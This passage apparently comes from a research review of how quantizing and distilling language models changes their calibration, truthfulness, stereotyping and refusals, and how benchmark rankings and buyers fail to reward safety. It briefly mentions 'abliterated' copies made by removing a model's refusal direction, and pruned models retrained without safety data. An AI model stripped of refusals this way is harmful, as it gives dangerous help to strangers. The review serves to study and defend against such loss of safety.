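The smaller model had developed a strong preference for certain answer positions. In one example, it chose option A in all four orderings of the same question, whichever answer was there. Averaging its probabilities over four orderings cut the ECE from 0.33 to 0.09 and restored most of the lost accuracy. But reading the 4-bit weights four times moves slightly more data than reading the 16-bit weights once, so this fix cancels the saving in data movement. Khan and colleagues used the simplest rounding method,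 and better ones would probably do less damage.

*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that average scores can also hide changes in the gap between a model's confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. In its tests, confidence shifted most when the sample data used for quantization was generic text, such as Wikipedia articles.

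A provider can protect users from some of these changes by setting its confidence thresholds on the build it serves. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested systems that answer only when their confidence is high enough. When the researchers set the threshold on the same quantized build that answered the questions, the error rate stayed below the 10% target at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Quantization affected how many questions the system answered more than it affected the error rate. A threshold copied from the original model might not keep errors below the target.

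### Calibration in distilled models

A student trained to match its teacher's output probabilities also copies its teacher's confidence, so an overconfident teacher tends to produce an overconfident student. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher had an average confidence of 74.5% on a set of algebra problems but got only 44.7% right. The student had 48% confidence and got 26.6% right. The researchers also trained a small classifier on the teacher's internal activations and taught a student with the classifier's probabilities, which were better calibrated than the teacher's. That student had 35.5% confidence and got 29.4% right.

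A well-calibrated teacher can still produce an overconfident student, because the student is usually less able and confidence that suits the teacher can be too high for the student. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that matching a teacher's probabilities transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied an extreme version of this mismatch, in which the teacher and student are the same model but only the teacher gets extra information, such as a worked solution. The teacher therefore has good reason to be certain, but the student learns to express the same certainty without that information. The table shows the results of training Qwen3-8B to use software tools this way.

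| Measure | Before | After self-distillation | After self-distillation with corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 97.1% | 99.6% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.7% | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| ECE | 0.324 | 0.321 | 0.228 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 39.6% | 8.5% | 55.5% |

Self-distillation barely changed the ECE, but the model stated nearly the same confidence for every answer, so its confidence was almost useless for finding mistakes. The correction replaced the teacher's certainty with the student's own success rate. For example, if the student solved a problem in three of eight attempts, the training text gave a confidence of 0.375.

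Zhang, Peng and colleagues' figures give mixed support for their claim that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse. On science questions, stated confidence rose from 90% to 97%, while accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, so the gap between them narrowed. The experiment is only indirect evidence about cheap models, because the student is no smaller than the teacher.

There is even less evidence for agents. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, concludes that whether calibration transfers to smaller student agents "remains largely untested". According to the review, the calibration gap between student and teacher will probably grow over long tasks, since a student's early mistakes lead it into situations that its teacher would rarely meet.

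### Factual errors

Abbas and colleagues tested truthfulness with two multiple-choice benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, 4-bit rounding changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and none of the changes was significant. On HaluEval, where the model chooses between a correct answer and an invented one, accuracy rose significantly for three of the eight models and fell significantly for three others.

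The HaluEval results depend heavily on how the tester reads the model's choice. One method attaches each answer to the question separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. Another lists the answers as A and B and checks which letter the model chooses. The table shows the effect of 4-bit rounding on one model, SmolLM2 1.7B, on the same 2,000 questions.

| Scoring method | Change in accuracy |
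|---|---|
| Separate answers, average score per token | +9.8 points |
| Separate answers, total score | +0.8 points |
| Letters, correct answer always first | −13.6 points |
| Letters, averaged over both orders | −7.3 points |

A researcher could use this model to argue that quantization makes models more truthful, less truthful or neither. Part of the reason is again the position of the correct answer. SmolLM2 135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer always came first and 0.5% when the order was reversed. Rounding to 4 bits changed how often models chose the first option in all eight cases, raising it in five and lowering it in three. But the methods still disagreed after the researchers balanced the positions.

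Having a model choose between two written answers is also a poor test of what it makes up on its own. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) cites older experiments on Llama 2 chat models in which hallucinations barely changed at 8 bits but increased noticeably at 4 bits. It also cites work in which distillation reduced hallucinations because the teacher's probabilities conveyed its uncertainty. That benefit would depend on the teacher's uncertainty being realistic, which it wasn't in the algebra experiment.

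### Flat averages and changed answers

Kaya's experiments showed that a refusal rate can stay the same while many individual decisions flip. With stereotyping, the flips can also move harm from one group to another. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about older people and 100 about younger people, and gives 20 stereotyped answers in each set. If a compressed copy gives 30 about older people and 10 about younger people, the total is still 40, but there are 50% more stereotyped answers about older people.

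*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) measured changes in social bias in 50 quantized builds of 10 models, using 13 bias tests. After correction for multiple comparisons, 11.4% of the average scores had changed significantly, about equally in both directions. Even where an average had not changed significantly, 13% to 14% of answers flipped on two of the tests, and 21% flipped on a test of longer conversations.

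The original model's least certain answers flipped 10% to 20% of the time, while its confident answers flipped less than 2% of the time on most tests. When Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers flipped. These results fit the idea that rounding reverses decisions with narrow margins. Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones, but 8-bit builds were consistently more stable than 4-bit builds. Plain 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2% of average scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

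The effects on particular groups varied widely. Across the quantized builds of Qwen2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% and those about men rose by 7%. The most extreme figures, a fall of 14.1% for short people and a rise of 18.6% for men, come from two different models, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, although Hua and colleagues describe the range as occurring within a single model. On the conversation test, 4-bit rounding also moved Qwen2.5 3B from fifth least biased to first, so a comparison of original models may not hold for the builds people download.

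The flip rates for open-ended answers are less reliable. On some of these tests, only 40% to 55% of the changes that the judge model reported were real, so Hua and colleagues treat the rates as upper limits.

Some flips at 8 bits may come from how questions are batched rather than from rounding the weights. Abbas and colleagues found that with one common 8-bit method, changing which questions shared a batch changed up to 6.4% of answers. In two of six models, this changed more answers than going from 16 bits to 8. The 4-bit format they tested was almost unaffected.

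#### New stereotypes at low precision

Rath and Maliakkal looked more closely at BBQ, one of the tests that Hua and colleagues used. A BBQ question might describe an old man and a young man trying to book a taxi and ask which one struggled with the phone. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the correct answer is always "unknown". Rath and Maliakkal ran 12,148 such questions five times each on three models at five precisions.

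The table shows the percentage of questions on which the quantized build gave at least one stereotyped answer, among those on which the original model gave none in five runs. The last two columns show how much worse each build became at predicting text, measured by perplexity.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity rise, 4 bits | Perplexity rise, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
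| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

This count can only go up, because it ignores questions on which the model became less biased. It also includes some chance variation, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.3. If a model has a 5% chance of giving a stereotyped answer on each run, it has a 77% chance of giving none in five runs and a 23% chance of giving at least one in the next five, even if the model has not changed. The very small figures at 8 bits suggest that chance explains little of the result at 4 bits and even less at 3.

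At 3 bits the average also changed, with stereotyped answers rising from 17.5% to 24.2% and "unknown" answers falling from 76.4% to 63.1%. Rath and Maliakkal argue that standard quality checks would miss the problem. That is plausible for Mistral, but Phi's perplexity rose by 83%, which any quality check should catch.

The two studies seem to disagree, with Hua and colleagues finding no overall trend in bias and Rath and Maliakkal finding an increase. Precision explains part of the difference, since Hua and colleagues stopped at 4 bits and the clearest damage came at 3. The two studies also scored BBQ differently. Hua and colleagues compared the probabilities of the written answers, and their models gave almost no probability to "unknown". The models' uncertainty clustered near the level expected from an even split between the two people, so many of these choices were nearly even and easy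 to flip. Rath and Maliakkal asked for a letter, and their models usually chose "unknown". Abbas and colleagues saw the same contrast within one model, Llama 3.2 1B, which chose "unknown" on 0.6% of ambiguous questions when scored by answer probabilities and 47.8% when asked for a letter.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

BBQ measures which answer a model picks, while users mostly read what it writes. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the first results from comparing the two. Quantized models still refused harmful requests and picked the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests, but about a quarter of their open-ended answers contained stereotypes, in all eight languages tested.

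The prompts were everyday requests for advice. In one, a landlord asks about student and middle-aged tenants who are behind on rent. A heavily compressed model's reply to a Russian-speaking user included the claim that studies show women have more developed emotional intelligence on average.

That share stayed between 24% and 27% at every compression level examined, and whether it rose depended on the judge model. These first results were therefore clearer evidence of a gap in safety testing than of harm from compression.

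The underlying paper, *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), has a December revision that tests eight precisions of Qwen3.6-27B and six of Gemma-4-31B. It also tests a 1-bit model called Bonsai-27B, which started out as Qwen3.6-27B and went through further training. Ferrara used two sets of open-ended prompts. MBTP contains multilingual requests like the landlord's, and CEB asks the model to continue an article that opens with a stereotype. The table shows how often answers endorsed the stereotype, as judged by Claude. The CEB figures exclude answers that only repeated the opening.

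| Build | Bits per weight | MBTP, endorsing | CEB, endorsing | BBQ, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 16 | 29.5% | 7.8% | 95.9% |
| Qwen, Q4 | 5.24 | 30.5% | 9.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen, IQ2 | 2.79 | 31.9% | 10.3% | 95.9% |
| Bonsai, 1-bit | 1.13 | 31.3% | 29.8% | 88.1% |
| Gemma, original | 16 | 31.0% | 28.2% | 98.7% |
| Gemma, IQ2 | 2.22 | 33.4% | 45.1% | 100.0% |

The original models already endorsed stereotypes in about 30% of answers to the everyday requests, and no compressed build was clearly worse by 3 points or more. Reasoning made a much larger difference to Qwen than compression did, but it hardly mattered for Gemma. Qwen's Q8 build endorsed stereotypes in 17% of answers with reasoning on and 30% with it off. Switching off Qwen's reasoning to save tokens would therefore add far more stereotypes than quantizing it to 4 bits.

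The overall MBTP figures may not reflect a change in one language. In Qwen's French answers, endorsement rose as precision fell, and the 1-bit model showed a rise of 14 points. Ferrara made 96 comparisons of this kind, and about five would look significant by chance, so the French result needs repeating.

The article continuations gave different results at very low precision. Down to 4.0 bits per weight, the share of answers that challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype stayed within 5 points of the original model's. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points in every build. Qwen's drop was partly due to the model breaking down, as 26% of its answers at 2.79 bits and 53% at 2.27 bits only repeated the opening. Gemma's lowest-precision build and the 1-bit model mostly kept writing and endorsed stereotypes more often.

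The standard checks showed little sign of the problem. The 1-bit model refused 98.8% of harmful requests, against 99.3% for the original Qwen, and lost only 8 points on BBQ. Gemma's lowest-precision build got every sampled BBQ question right but endorsed the stereotype in 45% of its article continuations. This is stronger evidence of harm from compression than the July version had, but it comes from precisions that most users avoid. Bonsai also went through further training, which may have changed its behaviour independently of the precision.

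The measured level of bias still depends on the judge. For the original Qwen on CEB, Claude found endorsement in 7.8% of answers and Gemini in 17.8%. When a human annotator labelled 80 of the English answers, Claude's overall rate was within a percentage point of the annotator's, and Gemini's was about 6 points too high. Both judges overcounted rebuttals, with shares of 76% and 63% compared with the annotator's 47%, so the size of the fall in rebuttals is less certain than its direction.

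Ferrara explains the pattern with the same margin formula that Shewale and colleagues used. Removing one bit roughly doubles the typical rounding noise, so the chance of a flip can stay negligible for several steps and then climb quickly. If the noise is 0.25 at 4 bits, 0.5 at 3 and 1.0 at 2, a decision with a margin of 1.0 would flip about 0.003% of the time at 4 bits, 2% at 3 and 16% at 2. A decision with a margin of 4.0 would almost never flip, even at 2 bits. If safety training gives refusals wide margins but does little to reduce stereotypes in ordinary writing, refusals would survive rounding that makes the stereotyping worse. This may hold for well-trained models of around 30 billion weights, but it can't be a general rule, because some of the small models in Kadadekar's audit lost most of their refusals at 4 bits.

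## Whether buyers and rankings reward safety

A compressed model that refuses fewer harmful requests or has picked up stereotypes does harm only if people use it. Buyers can easily see a model's price and benchmark scores, but few can see how it handles a harmful request. Whether less safe models spread through the market depends on how safety relates to price and benchmark scores, and on whether anyone checks for it.

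### Three kinds of selection

Suppose three hosts offer builds of the same model.

| Build | Quality score | Cost per 1,000 tasks | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 16-bit | 80 | $10 | 95% |
| B, 4-bit | 79 | $4 | 94% |
| C, 4-bit, another method | 79 | $4 | 60% |

A buyer who sees only quality and cost will probably reject A, which costs two and a half times as much for one extra point of quality. B and C look identical, so the buyer might as well choose between them at random. Half of such buyers end up with C, but neither its missing refusals nor any other aspect of safety affects their choice.

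Selection works against safety if lost refusals come with an advantage the buyer can see. If C's method also saved more memory, C might cost $3 and win every time. C would also win if it scored 81 because it attempted some harmless test questions that B declined. Safety benefits from selection if buyers can see the refusal rates in the last column and care about them. Buyers who insist on a rate of at least 90% would choose B and still get the full saving.

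If buyers and rankings ignore safety, unsafe builds make up the same share of use as they do of the builds on offer. For example, if a fifth of the cheap builds have lost many refusals, about a fifth of users get one. That share rises if buyers and rankings favor less safe builds and falls if they favor safer ones. Ignoring safety can still do harm, because buyers then get the average effect of compression, which was a 3.6-point drop in refusals across the eight small models that Abbas and colleagues rounded to 4 bits.

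Compression experiments mostly suggest that the link is weak. Across *UniComp*'s 17 builds, retained ability and retained safety were almost uncorrelated. In Kadadekar's audit, looking for the smallest file would have led a buyer towards the AWQ and GPTQ builds that lost refusals. But Kaya's tests suggest that file size was not the cause, so this pattern may not hold for other models.

### What price-and-score charts leave out

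Artificial Analysis benchmarks AI models and runs one of the main sites for comparing them. One of its founders says in a recorded talk, *State of the AI Model Landscape* (Conffab, 2026), that the site helps millions of users choose between models, and that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google all cited its results at recent launches.

One chart from Artificial Analysis (2026) plots models' scores on the company's Intelligence Index against their cost per task, with a line through the models on the cost-performance frontier. The differences in cost are large enough to give buyers a strong incentive to choose cheaper models. Among ten leading models that the company compared in October, the cost per task ranged from $0.96 to $13.04. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 58, at $10.04 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27.

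The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists their weights. Two components, weighted at 5% each, have some bearing on safety. One measures how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer when it can't give the right one. The other tests office automation and gives no credit for a task if the model violates a guardrail. None of the nine tests measures stereotyping, refusal of harmful requests or resistance to jailbreaks, so a build's refusal rate could fall from 95% to 60% without changing its score.

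Too much caution can lower a model's score, because on most of these tests a model gets no credit for a task it declines, even if it declined because a harmless request looked suspicious. The index can therefore penalise over-refusal but not a failure to refuse, so higher scores are slightly linked to fewer refusals.

Such charts also cover reasoning effort. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort, for $0.98 per task, so a buyer can see that the cheaper setting lowers the score by 23 points. The chart would not show the loss of safety Fu and colleagues found when they lowered GPT-OSS-120B's effort setting.

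Benjamin Dichter describes choosing a model this way in *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026), a post on the blog of the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro. He weighs a model's capability against the cost of each call. One project needed a model to read about ten thousand papers and decide whether each had reused data from a particular archive. The job cost a little over $100 in August, but would have cost several thousand dollars at March prices.

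Nobody sends harmful requests in a project like that, so it makes sense for Dichter to ignore the refusal rate. Calibration matters much more, because an overconfident model could miscount thousands of papers. Buyers like this, who don't need refusals, may account for much of the market's indifference to them. The danger arises when the same build becomes popular for public chatbots.

### What hosts disclose

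Anyone can quantize an open-weight model and upload the copy to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, or charge people to use it. The programmer Simon Willison, who blogs about language models, wrote in August 2025 that most AI labs leave quantization to the community and to outside hosts.

Some hosts disclose their precision. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, attaches a precision label to each host's copy of a model. OpenRouter's *PublicEndpointQuantization* lists the possible labels, which are "unknown" and eight number formats ranging from 4-bit integers to 32-bit floating point. Pydantic's software documentation describes a setting that restricts requests to hosts with chosen labels. A customer who knows about this setting can avoid 4-bit copies and hosts that do not state their precision.

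Buyers can learn little about safety from these labels. The "int4" label covers both AWQ and GPTQ, which can affect the same model's refusals differently. The labels also omit the sample data and the precision of the key-value cache, either of which can change how a model behaves. Willison similarly points out that customers can't reliably predict performance from a host's precision.

A 4-bit label can also cause needless alarm. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the precision at which developers released several models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came with most of their weights in the 4-bit MXFP4 format, while GLM-5.3 came in an 8-bit format. For the first two, a 4-bit build is the original, and the developer could have tested its safety before release. The argument about untested copies applies when a host rounds a model further than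 its developer did.

#### A ranking of hosts

In August 2026 Artificial Analysis began to rank hosts by how well their copies of models perform. It runs the official weights on its own machines and compares each host's results with its own. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), hosts quantize weights and make other changes that trade accuracy for higher speed and lower cost.

Some of the losses were large. On a tool-calling test, the reference copy of gpt-oss-120b scored 37%, while some hosts' copies scored 22%. On a set of hard academic questions, the GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest output limits got half the reference score or less. But most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

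Artificial Analysis attributed these gaps mainly to shorter outputs, not to rounding. The lowest-scoring hosts of the first two models produced about half as many tokens as the reference, because they cut answers off or used less reasoning. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same effort setting, so their customers were getting a lower level of reasoning than they had paid for.

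This ranking partly contradicts the premise that nobody between the developer and the user checks for differences. It tests tool calling, hard reasoning and recall from long documents, but not safety. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to adding a safety test. The current version runs 500 tasks three times, 250 questions ten times and 25 questions 25 times, or 4,625 runs per host. Running 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts once each would increase that total by less than a tenth, although so few prompts would detect only large losses of safety.

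Buyers may also have a financial reason to avoid badly compressed copies. In *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, the blogger collectgarbage compared the GLM 5.2 developer's own 8-bit service with 4-bit copies from two other hosts. The 4-bit copies used 6% more tokens per problem, and some replies ran until they hit the token limit, which the customer paid for. One of the two hosts cost 11% more. In another comparison, the list prices looked equal but one option cost 40% more. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which its developer had trained to run at 4 bits, seemed much more consistent between hosts.

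A customer who compared the cost of finished answers would therefore have avoided the altered copies of GLM 5.2 without thinking about safety. This protection works only if the damage shows up in ordinary work, so it would not help with the builds in Kadadekar's audit whose danger was hidden.

### Harm to other people

Even buyers who know a build's refusal rate might not pay for one that refuses harmful requests more reliably, because other people bear much of the harm when a model tells a stranger how to make a weapon. A company has more reason to pay for a model that is less overconfident, since it bears much of the harm from wrong answers itself. Stereotyping is often a mixed case, since a landlord who follows a biased answer may lose nothing while a tenant loses a home.

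Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on an original model and could switch to a compressed build for $40,000. The compressed build would answer some requests that the original refuses, causing $70,000 of harm a month to other people, and the company would bear $7,000 of that through complaints and legal costs. The company would gain $53,000 a month by switching, but the company and everyone else together would lose $10,000. Better information would not change the company's decision, but legal duties could if they made it bear more of the harm.

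This suggests that buyers will probably care most about accuracy and calibration, where mistakes cost them money, and least about refusals.

### What companies say they want

Surveys of company buyers suggest that price matters less to them than the argument from cost assumes. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 3,003 US business decision makers in July for *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Of these, 500 worked at companies with at least 5,000 employees and 500 at companies with 1,000 to 4,999. The rest came from businesses of all sizes, most with fewer than 100 employees. A dash marks figures that Morning Consult does not give.

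| | 5,000 or more employees | 1,000 to 4,999 | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call accuracy and quality very important | 78% | 83% | 72% |
| Call total cost very important | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Rank of total cost among 12 factors | 8th | 12th | 6th |
| Changed their setup mainly or partly for quality | 49% | 65% | – |
| Changed it mainly or partly for lower cost | 22% | 28% | – |

At the largest companies, 75% also called security, privacy and data handling very important, and 73% said the same of legal, risk and compliance requirements. The bottom two rows cover only companies that changed their AI setup in the past year, and count the reasons respondents called major. These rows are more informative because they concern a decision the company actually made.

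The survey is good evidence that large companies don't simply buy the cheapest AI, but much weaker evidence that they select for safety. Respondents could call every factor very important without giving anything up, and about half of those at the largest companies called cost very important. Asking how much more they would pay for a safer model would have been a stricter test.

The survey also covered platforms, of which Microsoft Copilot was the most common, approved or in use at 73% of the largest companies. A company that buys Copilot leaves most decisions about precision and reasoning length to Microsoft, which pays for inference. Even if the company's executives put quality first, the supplier may look for ways to economise.

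Data security is also different from the safety of a model's answers. A model could keep every company document secure and still give a user instructions for a bomb. Accuracy is closer to truthfulness and calibration, which compression can disturb, and compliance could cover biased or harmful answers, but Morning Consult does not report what respondents had in mind.

In the survey, 45% of respondents at the largest companies expected to move more of their use to open-source or self-hosted models within a year. A company that hosts its own model has to choose which build to run, and that choice may fall to an engineer with a fixed number of chips rather than the executive who answered the survey.

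### What companies run

A survey of 100 executives at large companies around the world comes closer to showing how buyers behave (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz commissioned it and has a stake in the answer because it owns shares in OpenAI. The sample was not random and may over-represent companies that are ahead in using AI.

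Among Anthropic's customers, 75% were using Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its latest models at the time, and far fewer were using its older, cheaper models. OpenAI's customers more often stayed with older models that worked well enough, and 46% were using GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro. Of the companies surveyed, 65% said they preferred established suppliers where possible, because of trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing.

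These figures count companies, not requests. A company that gives Opus to 50 programmers and a small, cheap model to a million customers still counts as an Opus user, even if nearly all its conversations are with the cheap model. Companies may also choose the newest model for its abilities, in which case any gain in safety is incidental.

The preference for trusted suppliers is more relevant, because a buyer who can't measure safety may rely on a supplier whose reputation would suffer from a scandal. This is a crude way of selecting for safety, and it works best when the supplier both made the model and serves it. Wang and colleagues observe that startups, which their survey left out, often use fine-tuned open models, so this evidence lacks the customers most likely to use a model compressed by someone other than its developer.

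### How hallucination rates entered the rankings

Rankings can come to include a property that buyers previously had to take on trust. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025, which asks factual questions and gives models a reason to admit ignorance. The current version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

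It also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table uses October results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The published rates and scores imply the approximate numbers of right and wrong answers per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Hallucination rate | Net score | Cost per index task |
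|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 | $7.68 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 | $10.04 |

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all its answers. Opus's rate was 50% because it answered about 17 questions in 100 wrong, half of those it failed to get right. It answered more questions correctly than Carbon but had a lower net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The most expensive of these three models guessed the most, but GPT-6 Astra, at $6.25 per task, also had a rate of 50%, so price was a poor guide to the hallucination rate.

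Artificial Analysis also charts this net score against cost per task, so buyers can compare one kind of reliability with price. They can't use the Intelligence Index to make the same comparison for refusals.

The hallucination rate soon appeared in publicity and news coverage. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the new model's rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's gains on the main index partly to fewer hallucinations. The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate", although Argon's rate was lower.

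OpenAI put a hallucination rate in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that the rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, and that the rate for an earlier model fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the available model's performance. OpenAI's 2% and Artificial Analysis' 50% come from different measures, so buyers could form very different views of the model depending on which figure they saw.

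A visible rise in hallucination did not stop a model from climbing the ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% in November, up from its predecessor's 50%, yet it gained 5 points on the main index and overtook Carbon to reach second place. Because the hallucination rate has a weight of only 5%, the 9-point rise lowered Astra's index score by just 0.45 points (9 × 0.05). Even the whole gap between Astra's 59% and Carbon's 11% accounts for only 2.4 index points, which a developer could make up by gaining 16 points on one of the coding tests, which has a weight of 15%.

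Even a small weight on hallucination can remove the incentive to guess, though. Suppose a model knows half the answers and leaves the rest blank. If it guessed at the rest and got a tenth of them right, its accuracy would rise from 50% to 55%, which would add half an index point because accuracy has a weight of 10%. But its hallucination rate would rise from zero to 100%, which would subtract 5 points.

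Another ranking tests for a weakness that compression can cause. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis, which compares models on tasks such as classifying documents, checks whether a model's choice stays the same when someone moves or rewords the options. Rounding to 4 bits made some small models strongly prefer one answer position, and a check like this could expose that preference if someone ran it on the compressed version.

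### Demand for fewer refusals

Nearly every buyer wants fewer hallucinations, so a ranking can treat a lower rate as better. Buyers disagree about how readily a model should refuse requests. A children's tutoring service may want a model that declines anything doubtful, while a security company needs one that will discuss how attacks work. A single refusal column would mislead one of them, so a useful ranking would have to show refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

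Over-refusal also costs money. Suppose a customer service assistant gets 100,000 requests a month, 100 of them harmful. It wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones, or 4,995, and each of those customers goes to a human agent at a cost of $4. A build that wrongly refuses only 1% would save about $16,000 a month. If that build refuses 75% of harmful requests instead of 95%, it gives 20 more harmful answers a month. The company sees the saving on its next bill but may never find out about the additional harmful answers.

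Something like this happened when Dhoka and colleagues pruned the Qwen2.5 1.5B model and retrained it without safety examples. The resulting model refused far fewer requests of both kinds, so a buyer who tried it on everyday questions would have had a good reason to prefer it to the original.

Some people look for models that don't refuse at all. Hobbyists share copies labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated", made by training a model not to refuse or by removing the refusal direction from its weights. People who use these copies include novelists and security researchers as well as people who intend harm. They choose the copies because the refusals are gone, which makes this the plainest case of selection against safety and distinguishes it from the problem of unnoticed changes.

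A less obvious kind of selection could occur when people try several ordinary compressed builds and keep the one they like. They would quickly notice a build that had become too cautious, such as the 4-bit Qwen2.5 0.5B that Abbas and colleagues tested. They would be less likely to notice one that had become too willing to help with harmful requests, because they rarely make any. Suppose ten builds come from an original that refuses 90% of harmful requests. Four still refuse 90%, three refuse 98% but also refuse some harmless requests, and three refuse 82%. Compression has left the average at 90%, but if users abandon the three cautious builds, the average among the other seven is 86.6%.

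## What it takes to cut cost and keep safety

Protecting a compressed model's safety uses up part of the money saved by compressing it. If it used up most of the saving, price competition would push companies to skip it. But if protection costs very little, price pressure can't explain much of the damage to safety, and a more likely cause is that nobody checks for it.

### Keeping some weights at 16 bits

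One way to prevent rounding damage is to leave the weights that matter most for safety unrounded. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto choose them in four steps:

1. Run small sets of 128 examples through the original model. The sets cover harmful requests, pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and ordinary text.
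2. Measure each weight's sensitivity on each set, meaning how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the model's loss.
3. Calculate a safety score, which is the sensitivity on harmful requests minus the sensitivity on ordinary text. Do the same for stereotypes and add the two scores.
4. Keep the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

Because the safety score subtracts a weight's sensitivity on ordinary text from its sensitivity on harmful requests, two weights that matter equally for safety can get different scores. A weight with a sensitivity of 0.9 on harmful requests and 0.2 on ordinary text scores 0.7. Another with 0.9 and 1.5 scores −0.6, so the method would round it sooner.

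The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that received a safe response in the three languages tested for safety.

| Model | Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | English | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemma 7B | Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma 7B | Arabic | 57.1 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
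| Llama 3.1 8B | Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

Llama's rise from 15% to 66% in Korean is too large to count as preservation. Keeping weights unchanged should bring the quantized model back towards the original's 15%, so rounding the other 40% probably pushed it towards refusing. Kaya's experiments showed that a particular pattern of errors can have this effect. Some of the gain could also be over-refusal, which the benchmarks can't detect because none contains harmless requests that look harmful. However, the protected Llama did better than the original on a test of ordinary instructions.

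A control experiment suggests that it matters which weights are protected. Reversing the fairness score, so that it protected weights important for general ability instead, produced a model that did worse on fairness than one with every weight rounded.

Protecting 60% of the weights cancels most of the saving. The table applies the method to a model with 70 billion weights, ignoring the small space that scales take up.

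| Share of weights kept at 16 bits | Average bits per weight | Size | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 35 GB | 75% |
| 20% | 6.4 | 56 GB | 60% |
| 40% | 8.8 | 77 GB | 45% |
| 60% | 11.2 | 98 GB | 30% |

At 60%, the model takes 11.2 bits per weight, so it no longer fits on one 80 GB chip and is larger than a plain 8-bit version, which takes 70 GB. Two of the 8-bit methods in the same study stayed within 4 points of the originals in all three languages. Anyone with room for the larger model could use one of those instead.

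Protecting 20% makes more economic sense than protecting 60%. On Llama, it reduced the rate of harmful answers on one test to 4.8%, from 6.0% with plain AWQ. But accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test fell to 73.8%, from 75.9% with plain AWQ, and the large gains in Korean and Arabic came from protecting 60%.

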